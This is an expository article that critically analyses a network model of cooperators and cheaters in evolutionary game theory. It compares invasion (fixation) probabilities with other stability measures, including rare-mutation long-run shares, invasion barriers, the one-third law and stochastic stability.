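As cheaters become common, they have fewer cooperators to exploit and their payoffs fall, but newcomers still often copy them because they are so numerous. Once the last cooperator is gone, everyone earns 0 and is equally likely to be a role-model. Having many links no longer makes an individual more likely to be copied, so the density falls to its value without selection, 2.9 links per individual at q = 0.8.

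The network therefore breaks up mainly after the cheaters have taken over. In the 2011 simulations, the delay between the takeover and the break-up was longer at higher p and q. The takeover leaves the cheaters with a dense network that they can't maintain. At q close to 1, however, a network of cheaters stays well connected, because newcomers link to nearly all of their role-model's neighbours whether or not those links benefit them.

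### Why a sparser network can contain a cheater

At intermediate q, the cooperators often live in several separate groups. Suppose each group has five members, all linked to one another. In a group without cheaters, every member earns 4 × 2 = 8. If one member becomes a cheater, it earns 4 × 3 = 12, more than anyone else in the network. Two cheaters in a group earn 9 each, three earn 6 each, and five earn 0.

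The cheaters still do better than the cooperators in their own group. But newcomers choose from the whole network, and from the third cheater onwards the cooperators in untouched groups earn more than the cheaters. The cheaters can therefore die out even after ruining their own group. Yang gives a similar explanation for the peak in persistence: cheaters gain at first, then lose fitness as they link to one another, while cooperators far from them do well together.

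This protection disappears when the groups merge into one dense network, because cheaters can then reach every cooperator. It is also weaker when selection is strong. In the example, the first cheater earns 12 and a cooperator in an untouched group earns 8. This makes the cheater 46 per cent more likely to be copied than the cooperator at δ = 0.1, but only 2 per cent more likely at δ = 0.005.

The 2011 paper also contains a formula for how q affects cooperation when selection is very weak. If mutation is rare and the population large, cooperators outnumber cheaters in the long run when

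b/c > (3 + 3ν + ν²) / (2ν + ν²), where ν = N(1 − q).

The quantity ν grows with the number of links that newcomers fail to copy. For N = 100, the required b/c is 1.1 at q = 0.9, 1.6 at q = 0.98 and 2.3 at q = 0.99. With b/c = 3, cooperators should prevail up to about q = 0.993. The formula doesn't contain p, which agrees with the 2016 finding that p has only a slight effect on the resilience of cooperation. The parameter p affects just one link per newcomer, while q affects all the others.

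But the formula applies only as δ approaches zero, and the collapse happens at lower q when selection is stronger. In Yang's long simulations at δ = 0.01, fragmented groups of cheaters were already lowering the average number of links when q was between 0.85 and 0.9. Cavaliere and colleagues accept that the formula captures the effects of q and p but does not fully describe the simulations.

### Restoration: the lone cooperator

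Cavaliere and colleagues then introduced one cooperator into a network of cheaters. The probability that it took over was higher at lower q but never reached 1 at any q or δ, and Yang adds that it was never large. The restoration curve has no steep section, unlike the persistence curve.

A lone cooperator's first difficulty is that no neighbour cooperates with it. If it has three links, it gives up 3 and receives nothing, so its payoff is −3. Its three neighbours earn 3 each and everyone else earns 0. The cooperator therefore has the lowest payoff in the network, unless it has no links and earns 0 like most cheaters.

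This first stage is at most a moderate handicap for a cooperator with three links. If its links stay the same, the chance that a newcomer copies it before the random draw removes it is 49 per cent at δ = 0.01 and 43 per cent at δ = 0.1, compared with 50 per cent for a neutral invader. With ten links, the average in an all-cheater network at q = 0.95, the chance at δ = 0.1 drops to 27 per cent.

Suppose a newcomer does copy the cooperator. With probability p = 0.6 it also links to the cooperator, and both receive a benefit for the first time. The original cooperator's payoff rises from −3 to −1. At q = 0.8 the second cooperator links to 2.4 of the three cheaters on average, so its payoff is about −0.4. A cheater linked to both cooperators now earns 6. Both cooperators do better than the lone cooperator did, but the cheaters next to them gain more from the arrival than they do.

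According to Cavaliere and colleagues, this is why cooperators spread slowly at first. They do better once they have formed a group of their own. Five cooperators all linked to one another and to no cheaters earn 8 each, and ten earn 18 each, while cheaters elsewhere earn 0. Newcomers then prefer to copy cooperators and join their group, which raises the group's payoffs further. In the 2011 simulations, successful invasions did go through such separate groups. The network rebuilt itself as the cooperators spread, whereas in a cheater invasion it falls apart only after the takeover.

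If p were 0, a newcomer could never link to the cooperator it copied, so the first pair could not form this way. But once p is well above zero, increasing it further makes little difference.

Restoration isn't more successful at low q, even though a lone cooperator has few cheaters to support there, because a sparse network also gives cooperators few chances to help one another. At q = 0.3, for example, all-cooperator and all-cheater networks are similar and have very few links. Yang explains that when selection is weak and q is low enough, invaders of both types succeed about equally often. At high q, the cooperator enters a well-connected network of cheaters, and its payoff is so low that newcomers seldom copy it.

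### What several cooperators can do

Cavaliere and colleagues conclude that restoring cooperation takes more than one cooperator. The preprint calls the stronger disturbance a "simultaneous" invasion by several cooperators, but the published article omits the word "simultaneous".

In the thesis, Yang still starts every trial with one cooperator, but selects the trials in which cooperators reach a certain share of the population and calculates how many of these end in a takeover. Cooperation has a realistic chance of returning only if the group of cooperators reaches a certain size. In the opposite experiment, the chance that cooperation survives doesn't drop sharply as the cheaters' share rises, so even a large number of cheaters doesn't guarantee that they take over.

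These results also need a neutral benchmark. In a population of N, k neutral invaders take over with probability k/N, so a larger group of cooperators would succeed more often than a single one even if it got no benefit from cooperating. Showing that cooperators need a critical mass requires a success rate that rises faster than their share of the population.

Letting one cooperator's strategy spread to ten individuals also differs from placing ten cooperators in the network at once. In a well-mixed population, the probability of a takeover would be the same either way. In a network, cooperators descended from a single founder tend to be linked to one another, because each copy has a 60 per cent chance of linking to its role-model and may also link to the role-model's cooperating neighbours. Ten cooperators placed at random among cheaters might have no links to one another, and each would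 start out like the lone cooperator. Ten placed as a connected group would benefit from one another's help from the beginning.

The same group's later paper, *Machine Learning for Evolutionary Graph Theory* (Yang, Cavaliere and colleagues, 2025), puts a few cheaters into fixed networks of cooperators and trains neural networks to predict from the early steps whether cooperation will collapse.

From the difference between the two experiments, Cavaliere and colleagues conclude that "cheaters' dominance is much more resilient than cooperators' dominance". Whether this follows depends on how persistence and restoration compare with the neutral benchmark. Cavaliere and colleagues instead see the main limitation as following a single invasion, which is unrealistic because real communities may face many. They also say that their results might be specific to the model's assumptions that newcomers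 link by imitation and can't choose their partners strategically.

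## What the difference between the two probabilities shows

Cavaliere and colleagues take ψ as a measure of how fragile a uniform population is. They find that a lone cheater's ψ becomes high at large q, while a lone cooperator's ψ does not reach 1 at any q. From this they infer that an all-cheater population is much more resilient than an all-cooperator one.

Treating ψ as a measure of fragility is reasonable if the populations are the same size and the disturbance is a single invader. The other two steps are weaker, because a restoration probability below 1 is almost uninformative and the comparison is between a cheater's success at one value of q and a cooperator's failure at all values.

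### Why restoration could never reach 1

A lone cooperator has no cooperating neighbours, so its payoff is zero or negative, while no cheater has a negative payoff. In each update step, the newcomer therefore copies the cooperator with probability at most 1/N, while the random draw removes the cooperator with probability exactly 1/N. The number of cooperators is thus at least as likely to fall to zero as to rise to two, so in at least half of all trials cooperation dies out before there are two cooperators.

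Restoration therefore can't exceed 0.5, whatever the values of q, δ, b and c. This limit follows from the rules of the model and would hold however successful an established group of cooperators was. A neutral invader in a population of 100 takes over in only 1 per cent of trials.

A lone cheater faces no such limit, because it collects b from every neighbour as soon as it arrives. In a fully connected network with b = 3, c = 1, δ = 0.1 and summed payoffs, it takes over in more than 99.99 per cent of trials.

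The two probabilities also have to be compared at the same q, because a cheater does best when q is close to 1 and a cooperator does better at lower q. For example, knowing that a cheater nearly always wins at q = 0.98 and that a cooperator usually loses at q = 0.6 doesn't show which population is more resilient at either value.

### From two probabilities to a share of time

One way to compare the two probabilities is to work out how much time a population would spend in each uniform state if invaders kept arriving. Suppose each newcomer has a small probability u of mutating, which means playing the opposite of its role model's strategy. If u is small enough, each mutant's strategy dies out or takes over before the next mutant appears. Each mutation is then like one trial of a perturbation experiment, and the population consists entirely of cooperators or entirely of cheaters nearly all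 the time.

Write ψ_C for the invasion probability of a cooperator among cheaters and ψ_D for that of a cheater among cooperators. An all-cooperator population produces a cheater with probability u per step, and the cheater takes over with probability ψ_D, so the population leaves this state with probability uψ_D per step. In the same way, it leaves the all-cheater state with probability uψ_C. In the long run it must switch in one direction as often as in the other. If x is the share of time it spends as all cooperators, then

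x · uψ_D = (1 − x) · uψ_C, and therefore x = ψ_C / (ψ_C + ψ_D).

The mutation rate cancels out. *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations* (Fudenberg and Imhof, 2006) proved that this reasoning is exact in the limit of rare mutation and extended it to any number of strategies. *Evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations with strong selection and weak mutation* (Fudenberg, Nowak and colleagues, 2006) derived the same result for the Moran process and defined a strategy as favoured if its long-run share is above one half.

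In the well-mixed population of 100 with averaged payoffs, ψ_C was 0.0058 and ψ_D was 0.0159. The population would therefore be all cooperators 27 per cent of the time and all cheaters 73 per cent. At u = 0.0001, an all-cooperator period would last about 630,000 steps on average and an all-cheater period about 1.7 million.

The long-run share of time that cooperation holds the population depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. Suppose that a cheater took over in 0.2 per cent of trials and a cooperator in 3 per cent. The cooperator would fail in 97 per cent of trials, but it would be 15 times as likely to take over as the cheater, so cooperation would hold the population 94 per cent of the time.

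### What else affects the long-run share

The long-run share depends on population size as well as on the game. In the well-mixed example with averaged payoffs, cooperators hold a population of 10 for 47 per cent of the time, a population of 100 for 27 per cent and a population of 1,000 for 0.005 per cent. The cheater's fitness advantage is about 1 per cent in all three, but an invasion takes more steps in a larger population, and the advantage applies at each step.

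The result also changes if the two kinds of mutation are not equally common, because each ψ must then be multiplied by the rate at which its mutants appear. If cooperators turned to cheating ten times as often as cheaters turned to cooperating, cooperation's share in the population of 100 would drop from 27 to 3.5 per cent. With the opposite imbalance, it would rise to 78 per cent.

Fudenberg and Imhof give a similar example with three strategies. Making the players of one strategy a hundred times less prone to mutate raised that strategy's share from 6 to 87 per cent in a population of 10, with no change in payoffs. In a population of 50, the same change left its share below 1 per cent.

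In some networks, mutation rates differ between the two uniform states even if every act of copying carries the same risk of error. Maciejewski and colleagues study a star, in which one central individual is linked to everyone else and the others are linked only to the centre. Individuals compare themselves with a neighbour and may imitate it. With summed payoffs, the centre of an all-cooperator star earns far more than the others, so they copy it almost every time they compare. In an all-cheater star everyone earns 0, and the outer individuals copy the centre only half the time. Since more copying means more errors, cheating mutants appear in a large star of cooperators about twice as often as cooperating mutants do in one of cheaters. Cavaliere and colleagues' model avoids this problem because exactly one newcomer arrives per step in either state.

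How rare mutation has to be depends on the game. According to *How small are small mutation rates?* (2012), a rate below 1/(N ln N), or about 0.002 for a population of 100, is enough for most games. The exceptions are games like the snowdrift game, where the best reply to either strategy is the other one. Mixed populations can last so long in these games that the rate must be below e⁻ᴺ/√N. For N = 100, that is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, which is too low for even one mutation to occur in any simulation that could be run.

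The general theorem of Fudenberg and Imhof assumes that a uniform population stays exactly as it is until a mutation occurs, but in Cavaliere and colleagues' model the links keep changing. The formula should still work if ψ is averaged over the networks that a settled population passes through, and if mutations are rare enough for the network to settle between them.

A related theorem has the same restriction. *Measures of success in a class of evolutionary models* (Allen and Tarnita, 2012) analysed populations of fixed size and structure. According to *A mathematical formalism for natural selection with arbitrary spatial and genetic structure* (2018), its main result is that three criteria for success under natural selection always agree when mutation is rare. The criteria may not agree when the structure itself evolves.

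### The same network with mutation

The 2011 study by Cavaliere and colleagues provides a check because it used the same network model with mutants appearing at u = 0.0001. For each setting, they ran one simulation from an all-cooperator population and another from an all-cheater one, both starting as random networks with four links per individual. They ran each simulation for 10⁸ steps and discarded the first million. A mutant appeared about every 10,000 steps, which is ten times the settling period in the 2016 experiments.

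With b/c = 3, p = 0.6 and δ = 0.01, cooperators' long-run share came close to 100 per cent at intermediate q. By the formula, a share of 99 per cent would mean that a lone cooperator was 99 times as likely to take over as a lone cheater. At b/c = 1.1, cooperators' share was still above 75 per cent over a large range of p and q, so the ratio of the two probabilities was at least 3. At b/c = 1.5, the share was above 90 per cent over an even larger range, so the ratio was at least 9. Cheaters were in the majority only when p was very low or q very high.

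At intermediate q and δ = 0.01, the all-cooperator population is more resilient, so the 2016 conclusion does not hold for the model in general. It may still hold at δ = 0.1, where persistence keeps falling as q increases.

The number of switches between the two states measures how much protection the network gives. The two simulations together produced about 20,000 mutants, of which about 200 would have taken over by chance alone. Networks at q = 0.3 have so few links that payoff makes little difference, so there were probably close to 200 switches there. At q = 0.6 there were about a hundred times fewer, perhaps two. This estimate is rough because it rests on so few events, but almost all the lone invaders must have failed, including the thousands of cheaters that arrived among cooperators.

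### What the weak-selection formula is about

The 2011 paper's formula for very weak selection gives the benefit-to-cost ratio that cooperators need at each q. This formula is a condition on the long-run share.

Cavaliere and colleagues derived it by tracing pairs of individuals back to their most recent common ancestor:

1. When the two lines of descent separate, one individual is a newcomer and the other its role-model, and they have a link with probability p.
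2. Each time a newcomer copies an individual in either line, the newcomer inherits the link to the other line with probability q. A lost link never comes back.
3. Each newcomer also has a small chance of mutating, so the two lines become less likely to play the same strategy as time passes.

Pairs with a recent common ancestor are therefore more likely both to be linked and to play the same strategy, so neighbours are more alike than two random members of the population, and a cooperator's benefits go mostly to other cooperators. If q is close to 1, links last so long that even distant relatives have them, and this advantage disappears. The parameter p drops out because it changes the number of links to cooperators and to cheaters by the same factor.

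In the simulations at b/c = 3, cheaters gained ground well before the formula's limit of q ≈ 0.993. Cavaliere and colleagues point to the reason in discussing a related calculation. When selection is extremely weak, the network looks the same whichever strategy is common. At δ = 0.01, however, cooperators build denser networks than cheaters do, so a lone cheater finds more neighbours to exploit than the formula allows for. The population's total payoff also differs. Under the formula it rises steadily with q, while in the simulations it peaked and then fell.

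The formula and the simulations give different points at which cooperation loses its majority, but in both cases cooperators are the majority over most of the range of q at b/c = 3.

### When both populations resist, or both give way

Outside the well-mixed donation game, the two invaders' fixation probabilities can both be above 1/N or both below it. The difference between them is then a poor measure of how stable either population is.

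In one game, individuals earn 1 when they play the same strategy as their partner and 0 otherwise. In a well-mixed population of 100 with averaged payoffs and δ = 0.1, a lone invader of either strategy takes over in only 0.17 per cent of trials, so both uniform populations resist invasion. If the payoffs are reversed, so that individuals earn 1 only when they differ from their partner, a lone invader of either strategy takes over in 3.6 per cent of trials, and neither population resists invasion. The difference between the two probabilities is zero in both games, so each strategy has a long-run share of one half, but a lone invader is 21 times as likely to take over in the second game.

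Maciejewski and colleagues therefore use two separate tests. A strategy has an advantage if its mutants are more successful than the other strategy's, and it is a beneficial mutation if its mutants do better than the neutral benchmark.

The table shows why this matters for resilience. The last two rows use invented values, and the average durations assume u = 0.0001.

| Population of 100 | ψ_D | ψ_C | All-cooperator period (steps) | All-cheater period (steps) | Cooperators' share |
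|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed, averaged payoffs | 0.0159 | 0.0058 | 630,000 | 1.7 million | 27% |
| Payoff ignored | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 million | 1 million | 50% |
| Both populations resist | 0.0005 | 0.0045 | 20 million | 2.2 million | 90% |
| Both give way | 0.05 | 0.45 | 200,000 | 22,000 | 90% |

In the last two rows, cooperators have the same long-run share, but cooperation collapses a hundred times as often when both populations collapse easily. So "resilient" can mean that a state rarely collapses or that it is more common in the long run, and a state can have one property without the other.

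In the 2011 simulations, Cavaliere and colleagues measured prosperity as the population's total payoff, as a percentage of what a fully connected network of cooperators would earn. In an all-cooperator network of 100, this is the average number of links per individual divided by 99, so ten links each give about 10 per cent. At q = 0.6, cooperation was very stable, but the population was not prosperous because cooperators lived in small, separate groups with few links. Prosperity was highest at a larger q, close to the value at which the population switched most often between cooperation and defection.

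In that range, long periods of well-connected cooperation alternated with short periods in which everyone cheated. All-cheater periods end only when a cooperator takes over, so the short ones here mean that ψ_C was high. The frequent collapses of cooperation mean that ψ_D was high too. A perturbation experiment that measured only persistence would have made cooperation look fragile there, although cooperators dominated the population most of the time.

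### Swings without any payoff

*Instability in Evolutionary Games* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2012) tested whether repeated collapse and recovery requires cheaters who exploit cooperators by removing payoff and the network from the 2011 model. (This is Zimo Yang, not Guoli Yang, who wrote the thesis on adaptive networks.) In each step, a newcomer copies the strategy of a randomly chosen individual, or with a small probability adopts the opposite strategy, and a random individual leaves.

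The population still spent most of its time with nearly everyone playing the same strategy, and occasionally switched to the other. When almost everyone plays one strategy, the newcomer and the individual that leaves usually both play it, so the number playing each strategy rarely changes. When the two strategies are about equally common, the number changes in about half of all steps, so the population soon moves to a different mixture. This pattern occurs only when mutation is rare. By the model's equations, a population of 100 would spend equal time at every mixture if the mutation rate were about 1 per cent, and would usually be mixed at higher rates.

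This model is the neutral benchmark run over time. With N = 100 and u = 0.0001, each uniform state lasts a million steps on average, so a simulation of 10⁸ steps contains about 100 switches. A long-lasting all-cheater population is therefore not evidence that cheaters are hard to displace. Cavaliere and colleagues (2016) suggest that the difficulty of restoring cooperation may point to two alternative states that arise from differences in network structure. But this model also has two long-lasting states, even though it has no network and cooperation has no effect.

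Zimo Yang and colleagues then added payoffs from the snowdrift game and let newcomers prefer successful role models. The swings changed to long periods of cooperation with short outbreaks of cheating. The number of links per newcomer made almost no difference when newcomers linked to random individuals. Cheaters dominated with the Prisoner's Dilemma and many links.

Yang and colleagues conclude that copying and mutation are the main cause of the instability, and that payoff and network structure are relatively unimportant. This convincingly explains why swings occur at all, but not how often they occur or which strategy prevails. Copying and mutation alone can't produce the hundredfold drop in switches at q = 0.6. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that random links make every network resemble a well-mixed population, whereas newcomers in the 2011 model link to their role-model's neighbours.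 This local copying of links produces separate groups of cooperators.

### Repeated invasion

A single trial overstates the stability of both populations, because in reality invaders may keep arriving. If each one arrives after the previous one has disappeared and the network has settled, a population survives m invaders with probability (1 − ψ)ᵐ. In the well-mixed example, cooperation survives one cheater in 98.4 per cent of cases but survives 100 in only 20 per cent. After 43 cheaters, the chance that it has collapsed is about 50 per cent. An all-cheater population would reach that 50 per cent chance after 120 lone cooperators, and a neutral population after 69 invaders.

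A persistence of 98.4 per cent doesn't protect cooperation for long, and cooperation can still return with a restoration probability of only 0.58 per cent, because the outcome depends on the number of attempts each side can expect. A population that meets many potential cheaters and few potential cooperators may end up dominated by cheaters even when ψ_C is larger than ψ_D.

Cavaliere and colleagues accept in the 2016 article that mutation would turn a single invasion into an endless sequence of collapses and recoveries. They also simulated this case at several mutation rates and examined each collapse and recovery separately. Most of their warning signs still worked, which supports their method of detecting a coming collapse but is not evidence about which population is more resilient.

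### What remains of the 2016 conclusion

The conclusion holds up well at high q. In the fully connected network from the earlier example, with summed payoffs, a lone cheater took over in 64 per cent of trials and a lone cooperator practically never did. The cheater's probability of taking over is therefore higher than both the cooperator's and 1/N, and with symmetric mutation, cooperation's long-run share would be practically zero. The 2011 study also found that cheaters prevail at very high q.

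Cheaters' dominance is also more resilient if resilience means how badly a population can do against one invader in the worst conditions. A lone cooperator fails at least half the time at every q, so an all-cheater population always has at least an even chance of surviving one. But at high q and strong selection, a single cheater almost always overturns an all-cooperator population. This is a much narrower claim than saying that cheaters' dominance is more resilient in general. It applies to the one-shot game, since Cavaliere and colleagues did not study repeated games, in which the asymmetry can be reversed.

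If q rises until cooperation collapses and then returns to its earlier value, cooperation doesn't come back by itself. The population is now all cheaters, and cooperation returns only once a cooperator succeeds in spreading. Even at a q where cooperators would prevail in the long run, the first attempt will probably fail. Someone who can make only one attempt would be right to call cooperation hard to restore.

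However, a single cooperator can be enough to restore cooperation, so the article goes too far in stating that more than one is needed. In the 2011 simulations, mutants appeared one at a time, thousands of steps apart, and cooperation still returned repeatedly. Having several cooperators raises the chance that a given attempt succeeds.

How much additional cooperators help depends on whether cooperators can form a group of their own. In the fully connected network above, each cooperator benefits everyone else equally, and even 90 cooperators facing ten cheaters win only about four times in 100,000. At a somewhat lower q, the network is still dense, but newcomers don't get all of their role model's links. A group of cooperators can then have more links among themselves than to cheaters, in which case adding members raises their payoffs faster than it raises the payoffs of the cheaters around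 them.

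## How invasion probability differs from other measures of stability

Biologists, economists and ecologists have developed several other measures of stability. They capture different properties from ψ, and some would rank the same two populations in the opposite order.

### Evolutionary stability in a finite population

Nowak and colleagues adapted the ESS test to a population of N individuals. A resident strategy is a finite-population ESS if it meets two conditions against every alternative:

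- A single mutant has lower fitness than the residents, so selection opposes its first spread.
- The mutant's ψ is below 1/N, so selection opposes its takeover.

In the one-shot donation game in a well-mixed population, cheating always meets both conditions and cooperation meets neither. But the conditions don't measure how strongly a population resists invasion. In the earlier worked example, the all-cheater population meets both whether payoffs are averaged or summed, yet a lone cooperator occasionally takes over with averaged payoffs and practically never does with summed payoffs.

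The conditions can conflict in other games. In an example from Taylor and colleagues where fitness equals payoff, strategy A earns 2.9 against itself and 1.8 against B, while B earns 2.2 against A and 2 against itself. A lone A does worse than the B residents, so selection opposes its initial spread. Yet in populations of 10 to 76, the lone A's chance of taking over is higher than 1/N.

This happens because the first condition applies only when there is one mutant, while ψ depends on the fitness ratio at every stage of the invasion. Individuals playing A do well against each other, so their disadvantage shrinks and then reverses as they become more common. In a fairly small population, they often get past the initial disadvantage by chance. In populations of 77 or more, the disadvantage lasts too long, and ψ falls below 1/N again.

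Nowak and colleagues show that a mutant can have nearly an even chance of taking over a population that passes the ordinary ESS test. Suppose that two mutants would earn an enormous payoff from each other. To take over, a lone mutant then only needs to be copied once before it is removed, and under weak selection this happens almost half the time. For any population size, some payoff is large enough to make the chance of takeover this high.

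The opposite conflict occurs in another of Taylor and colleagues' games, where A earns 1.9 against itself and 1.1 against B, and B earns 2 against A and 1 against itself. Whichever strategy is rare does better, so a lone B has an advantage over A residents. But in populations of 650 or more, B's ψ is below 1/N, because the two strategies tend to settle into a mixture from which A is more likely to take over eventually. The all-A population would count as resistant in a perturbation experiment, although selection favours every B that enters it.

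Such conflicts can occur even in large populations where mutants differ only slightly from residents. Molina and Earn (2021), in *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models*, prove that for any population size there are games in which selection opposes the initial spread of mutants arbitrarily similar to residents but favours their takeover.

In Molina and Earn's main example, 200 individuals meet in random groups of five and contribute to a common good. Each member's benefit is the square of the group's total contribution, and its cost rises with its own contribution. All residents contribute about 0.257. A lone mutant that contributes slightly more or less has lower fitness than the residents. But because the benefit is the square of the total, two mutants in the same group that deviate in the same direction gain from each other. By Molina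 and Earn's formula, mutants have an advantage once there are two of them. By the time one resident is left, this advantage is about 266 times as large as the first mutant's disadvantage. They ran ten million simulations for each mutant strategy, and the results agreed with the prediction that selection favours takeover by the mutants.

They also found games in which some copying rules favour the mutants' takeover and others oppose it, however large the population is. The first condition is the same under all these rules because it only compares fitness, whereas ψ also depends on how fitness differences turn into copies. According to *Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* (2014), the finite-population test becomes equivalent to the ordinary ESS test when selection is strong.

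### The invasion barrier

The invasion barrier is the share of invaders above which selection starts to favour them. A related measure, the basin of attraction of a uniform population, is the range of mixtures from which selection leads to that population. Cooperators have no invasion barrier against cheaters in the one-shot donation game, because cheaters earn more than they do in every mixture. A barrier appears when partners meet repeatedly and cooperators can respond to what their partners did.

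The standard example is Tit-for-Tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. In each round, an individual earns 5 for cheating a cooperator, 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both cheat, and 0 for cooperating with a cheater. The table gives the totals over ten rounds when reciprocators, who play Tit-for-Tat, meet individuals who always cheat.

| Payoff to | against a reciprocator | against a cheater |
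|---|---|---|
| a reciprocator | 30 | 9 |
| a cheater | 14 | 10 |

In a ten-round game, a cheater gains 5 from a reciprocator in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine. If x is the share of reciprocators in a large population, reciprocators earn 30x + 9(1 − x) on average and cheaters earn 14x + 10(1 − x). These payoffs are equal at x = 1/17, or about 6 per cent. Selection favours reciprocators above this barrier and cheaters below it.

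Uniform populations of reciprocators and of cheaters both pass the ordinary ESS test, since a lone invader of either kind earns less than the residents. Their invasion barriers are very unequal, however, because the reciprocators' basin of attraction covers 16/17 of all mixtures and the cheaters' covers only 1/17.

### The one-third law

Nowak and colleagues found that when selection is weak and the population is large, a lone invader's ψ is above 1/N if its barrier is below one third. In *The one-third law of evolutionary dynamics*, Ohtsuki, Bordalo and Nowak (2007) explain why the threshold is one third.

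An invasion by a neutral strategy starts with one individual and ends when the strategy disappears or takes over. Counting only the update steps that change the numbers, an average of 2(N − j)/N steps occur when a population of N contains j invaders, so most occur while invaders are in the minority. Over the whole invasion, individuals of both types therefore meet residents twice as often as invaders. Weak selection hardly changes these proportions, so the invasion probability depends on each strategy's average payoff when one third of its partners are invaders and two thirds are residents.

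For a lone reciprocator among cheaters, these averages are:

- reciprocators: (30 + 2 × 9)/3 = 16
- cheaters: (14 + 2 × 10)/3 ≈ 11.3

Selection favours a reciprocator's takeover, although the reciprocator earns less than everyone else when it arrives. For a lone cheater among reciprocators, the average payoffs are (10 + 2 × 14)/3 ≈ 12.7 for cheaters and (9 + 2 × 30)/3 = 23 for reciprocators, so selection opposes the cheater.

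In a well-mixed population of 100 with averaged payoffs, exponential fitness and δ = 0.01, a lone reciprocator has an exact probability of 2.6 per cent of taking over, compared with 1 per cent for a neutral invader. For a lone cheater, the probability is about 1 in 55,000. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* reports a similar probability, 1.3 per cent, for one Tit-for-Tat player among 99 cheaters under different payoffs.

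A large basin of attraction doesn't guarantee that a lone invader will do well. With these payoffs, the barrier for reciprocators is 1/(2m − 3) if partners meet for m rounds on average. At m = 2.75 it is 0.4, so reciprocators have the larger basin, but selection opposes both a lone reciprocator and a lone cheater, whose barrier is 0.6. Traulsen and Hauert explain that selection opposes both invaders whenever the barrier lies between one third and two thirds. A strategy whose barrier is below one half has a larger ψ than the other strategy, even if both values are below 1/N.

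### Why the barrier can't replace ψ

The barrier depends only on the payoffs, while ψ also depends on population size and selection strength. The table shows the effect of these two factors for Tit-for-Tat over ten rounds. The third column gives the smallest number of reciprocators that earn more than the cheaters around them, and the fourth gives the smallest number that have at least a 50% chance of taking over.

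| Population | δ | Reciprocators needed to earn more | Reciprocators needed for an even chance | ψ of one reciprocator | ψ ÷ neutral benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 8 | 20 | 0.026 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 8 | 9 | 0.044 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 0.0030 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 61 | 82 | 0.0049 | 4.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 590 | 592 | 0.000088 | 0.88 |

In all five rows the barrier is close to 1/17 of the population. In the last row a lone reciprocator does worse than a neutral invader, although the barrier is far below one third, because δN is 100 and selection is no longer weak. *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* states that the one-third law holds if the weak-selection limit is taken before the large-population limit. Ohtsuki and colleagues found that, for selection to favor a lone invader, the barrier must be below one third when selection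 is stronger and close to zero when it is very strong.

Nowak (2006), in *Games in Finite Populations*, explains why a lone reciprocator does best in a population of intermediate size. In a very small population it is at a disadvantage because it helps its competitors, and in a very large one it has too little chance of reaching the barrier. With ten rounds and weak selection, selection favours reciprocity only if the population has at least four members.

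Crossing the barrier also does not guarantee a takeover. In the first row of the table, eight reciprocators earn more than the cheaters but take over in only 21 per cent of trials, because their advantage is tiny and chance can easily push their number down again.

The barrier has a practical advantage, because an experimenter can estimate it without following any invasion to the end. Ohtsuki and colleagues point out that measuring a ψ close to 1/N takes on the order of N trials. They suggest measuring the fitness of the two types once, in a large population in which a third of the individuals are invaders. This gives the direction of selection on a lone invader if selection is weak, but not ψ itself.

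### How many invaders it takes

Another measure of stability is the number of invaders needed for an even chance of taking over. In the donation game with averaged payoffs and 100 individuals, this number is about 38 for cheaters and about 62 for cooperators. The two add up to 100 because they describe the same mixed population. With summed payoffs, a single cheater among 99 cooperators takes over more than half the time.

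This measure concerns large disturbances, while ψ concerns the smallest possible one, a single invader. A change can make a population more stable by one measure and less stable by the other. When δ rises from 0.01 to 2 in the Tit-for-Tat example, a lone reciprocator becomes about nine times less likely to take over, but the group needed for an even chance of takeover shrinks from 20 to 8. Strong selection puts the first few reciprocators at a severe disadvantage but makes success almost certain once they pass the barrier. Whether it makes the all-cheater population more stable therefore depends on whether invaders arrive alone or in groups.

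### Stochastic stability

Economists usually use a different measure, stochastic stability, which Dean Foster and Peyton Young introduced in 1990 for populations in which random errors keep disturbing selection. As the errors become rarer, the population spends nearly all its time in one state, which is called stochastically stable.

Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, applied this approach to finite populations with mutations in every period. Selection in their model is deterministic, so the more successful strategy always spreads unless mutations counteract it. The population leaves a stable state only when enough individuals mutate at about the same time to make the other strategy more successful. In the long run, the state that takes more mutations to leave persists.

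In the Tit-for-Tat population of 100, it takes 8 mutations to leave the all-cheater state and 93 to leave the all-reciprocator state, so the all-reciprocator state is stochastically stable. Glenn Ellison later extended the counting to games with more states. The radius in his method is the number of mutations needed to leave a state's basin of attraction, and the coradius is the largest number needed to reach it from elsewhere. *Emergence of specialized third-party enforcement* uses both to work out when a society ends up cooperating or defecting.

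Perturbation experiments differ from this approach because chance affects copying as well as mutation. Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2008) explain in *Strategy abundance in 2 × 2 games for arbitrary mutation rates* that a single invader can then drift across the barrier, which makes the wait much shorter. If each of 100 cheaters mutated with probability 0.0001 in each period, eight or more would mutate in the same period about once in 5 × 10²⁰ periods. In the Moran process with δ = 0.01 and one mutant per 10,000 steps, the wait for a lone reciprocator to take over would average about 390,000 steps.

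Antal and colleagues nevertheless show that both approaches usually identify the same strategy as more common in the long run. This holds for any mutation rate and selection strength if payoffs add up over partners and copying depends only on payoff differences. In the Moran process with linear fitness, it holds only under weak selection.

Counting mutations and comparing invasion probabilities can identify the same strategy as more common but give very different estimates of how common it is. In the one-shot donation game, one cheater is enough for the population to leave the all-cooperator state, but all 100 individuals would have to switch at once to leave the all-cheater state. Counting mutations therefore implies that the population cheats practically all the time. The two invasion probabilities calculated earlier, with averaged payoffs and δ = 0.01, give cheaters a long-run share of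 only 73 per cent. Counting mutations works well when selection is strong enough that the chance of a strategy spreading against it is negligible, but it becomes unreliable when chance plays a large part.

### Return time

Ecologists often measure how quickly a system recovers from a disturbance. In a perturbation experiment, this return time is the number of update steps until a failed invader's strategy disappears. It complements ψ, which counts only the trials in which the invader succeeds.

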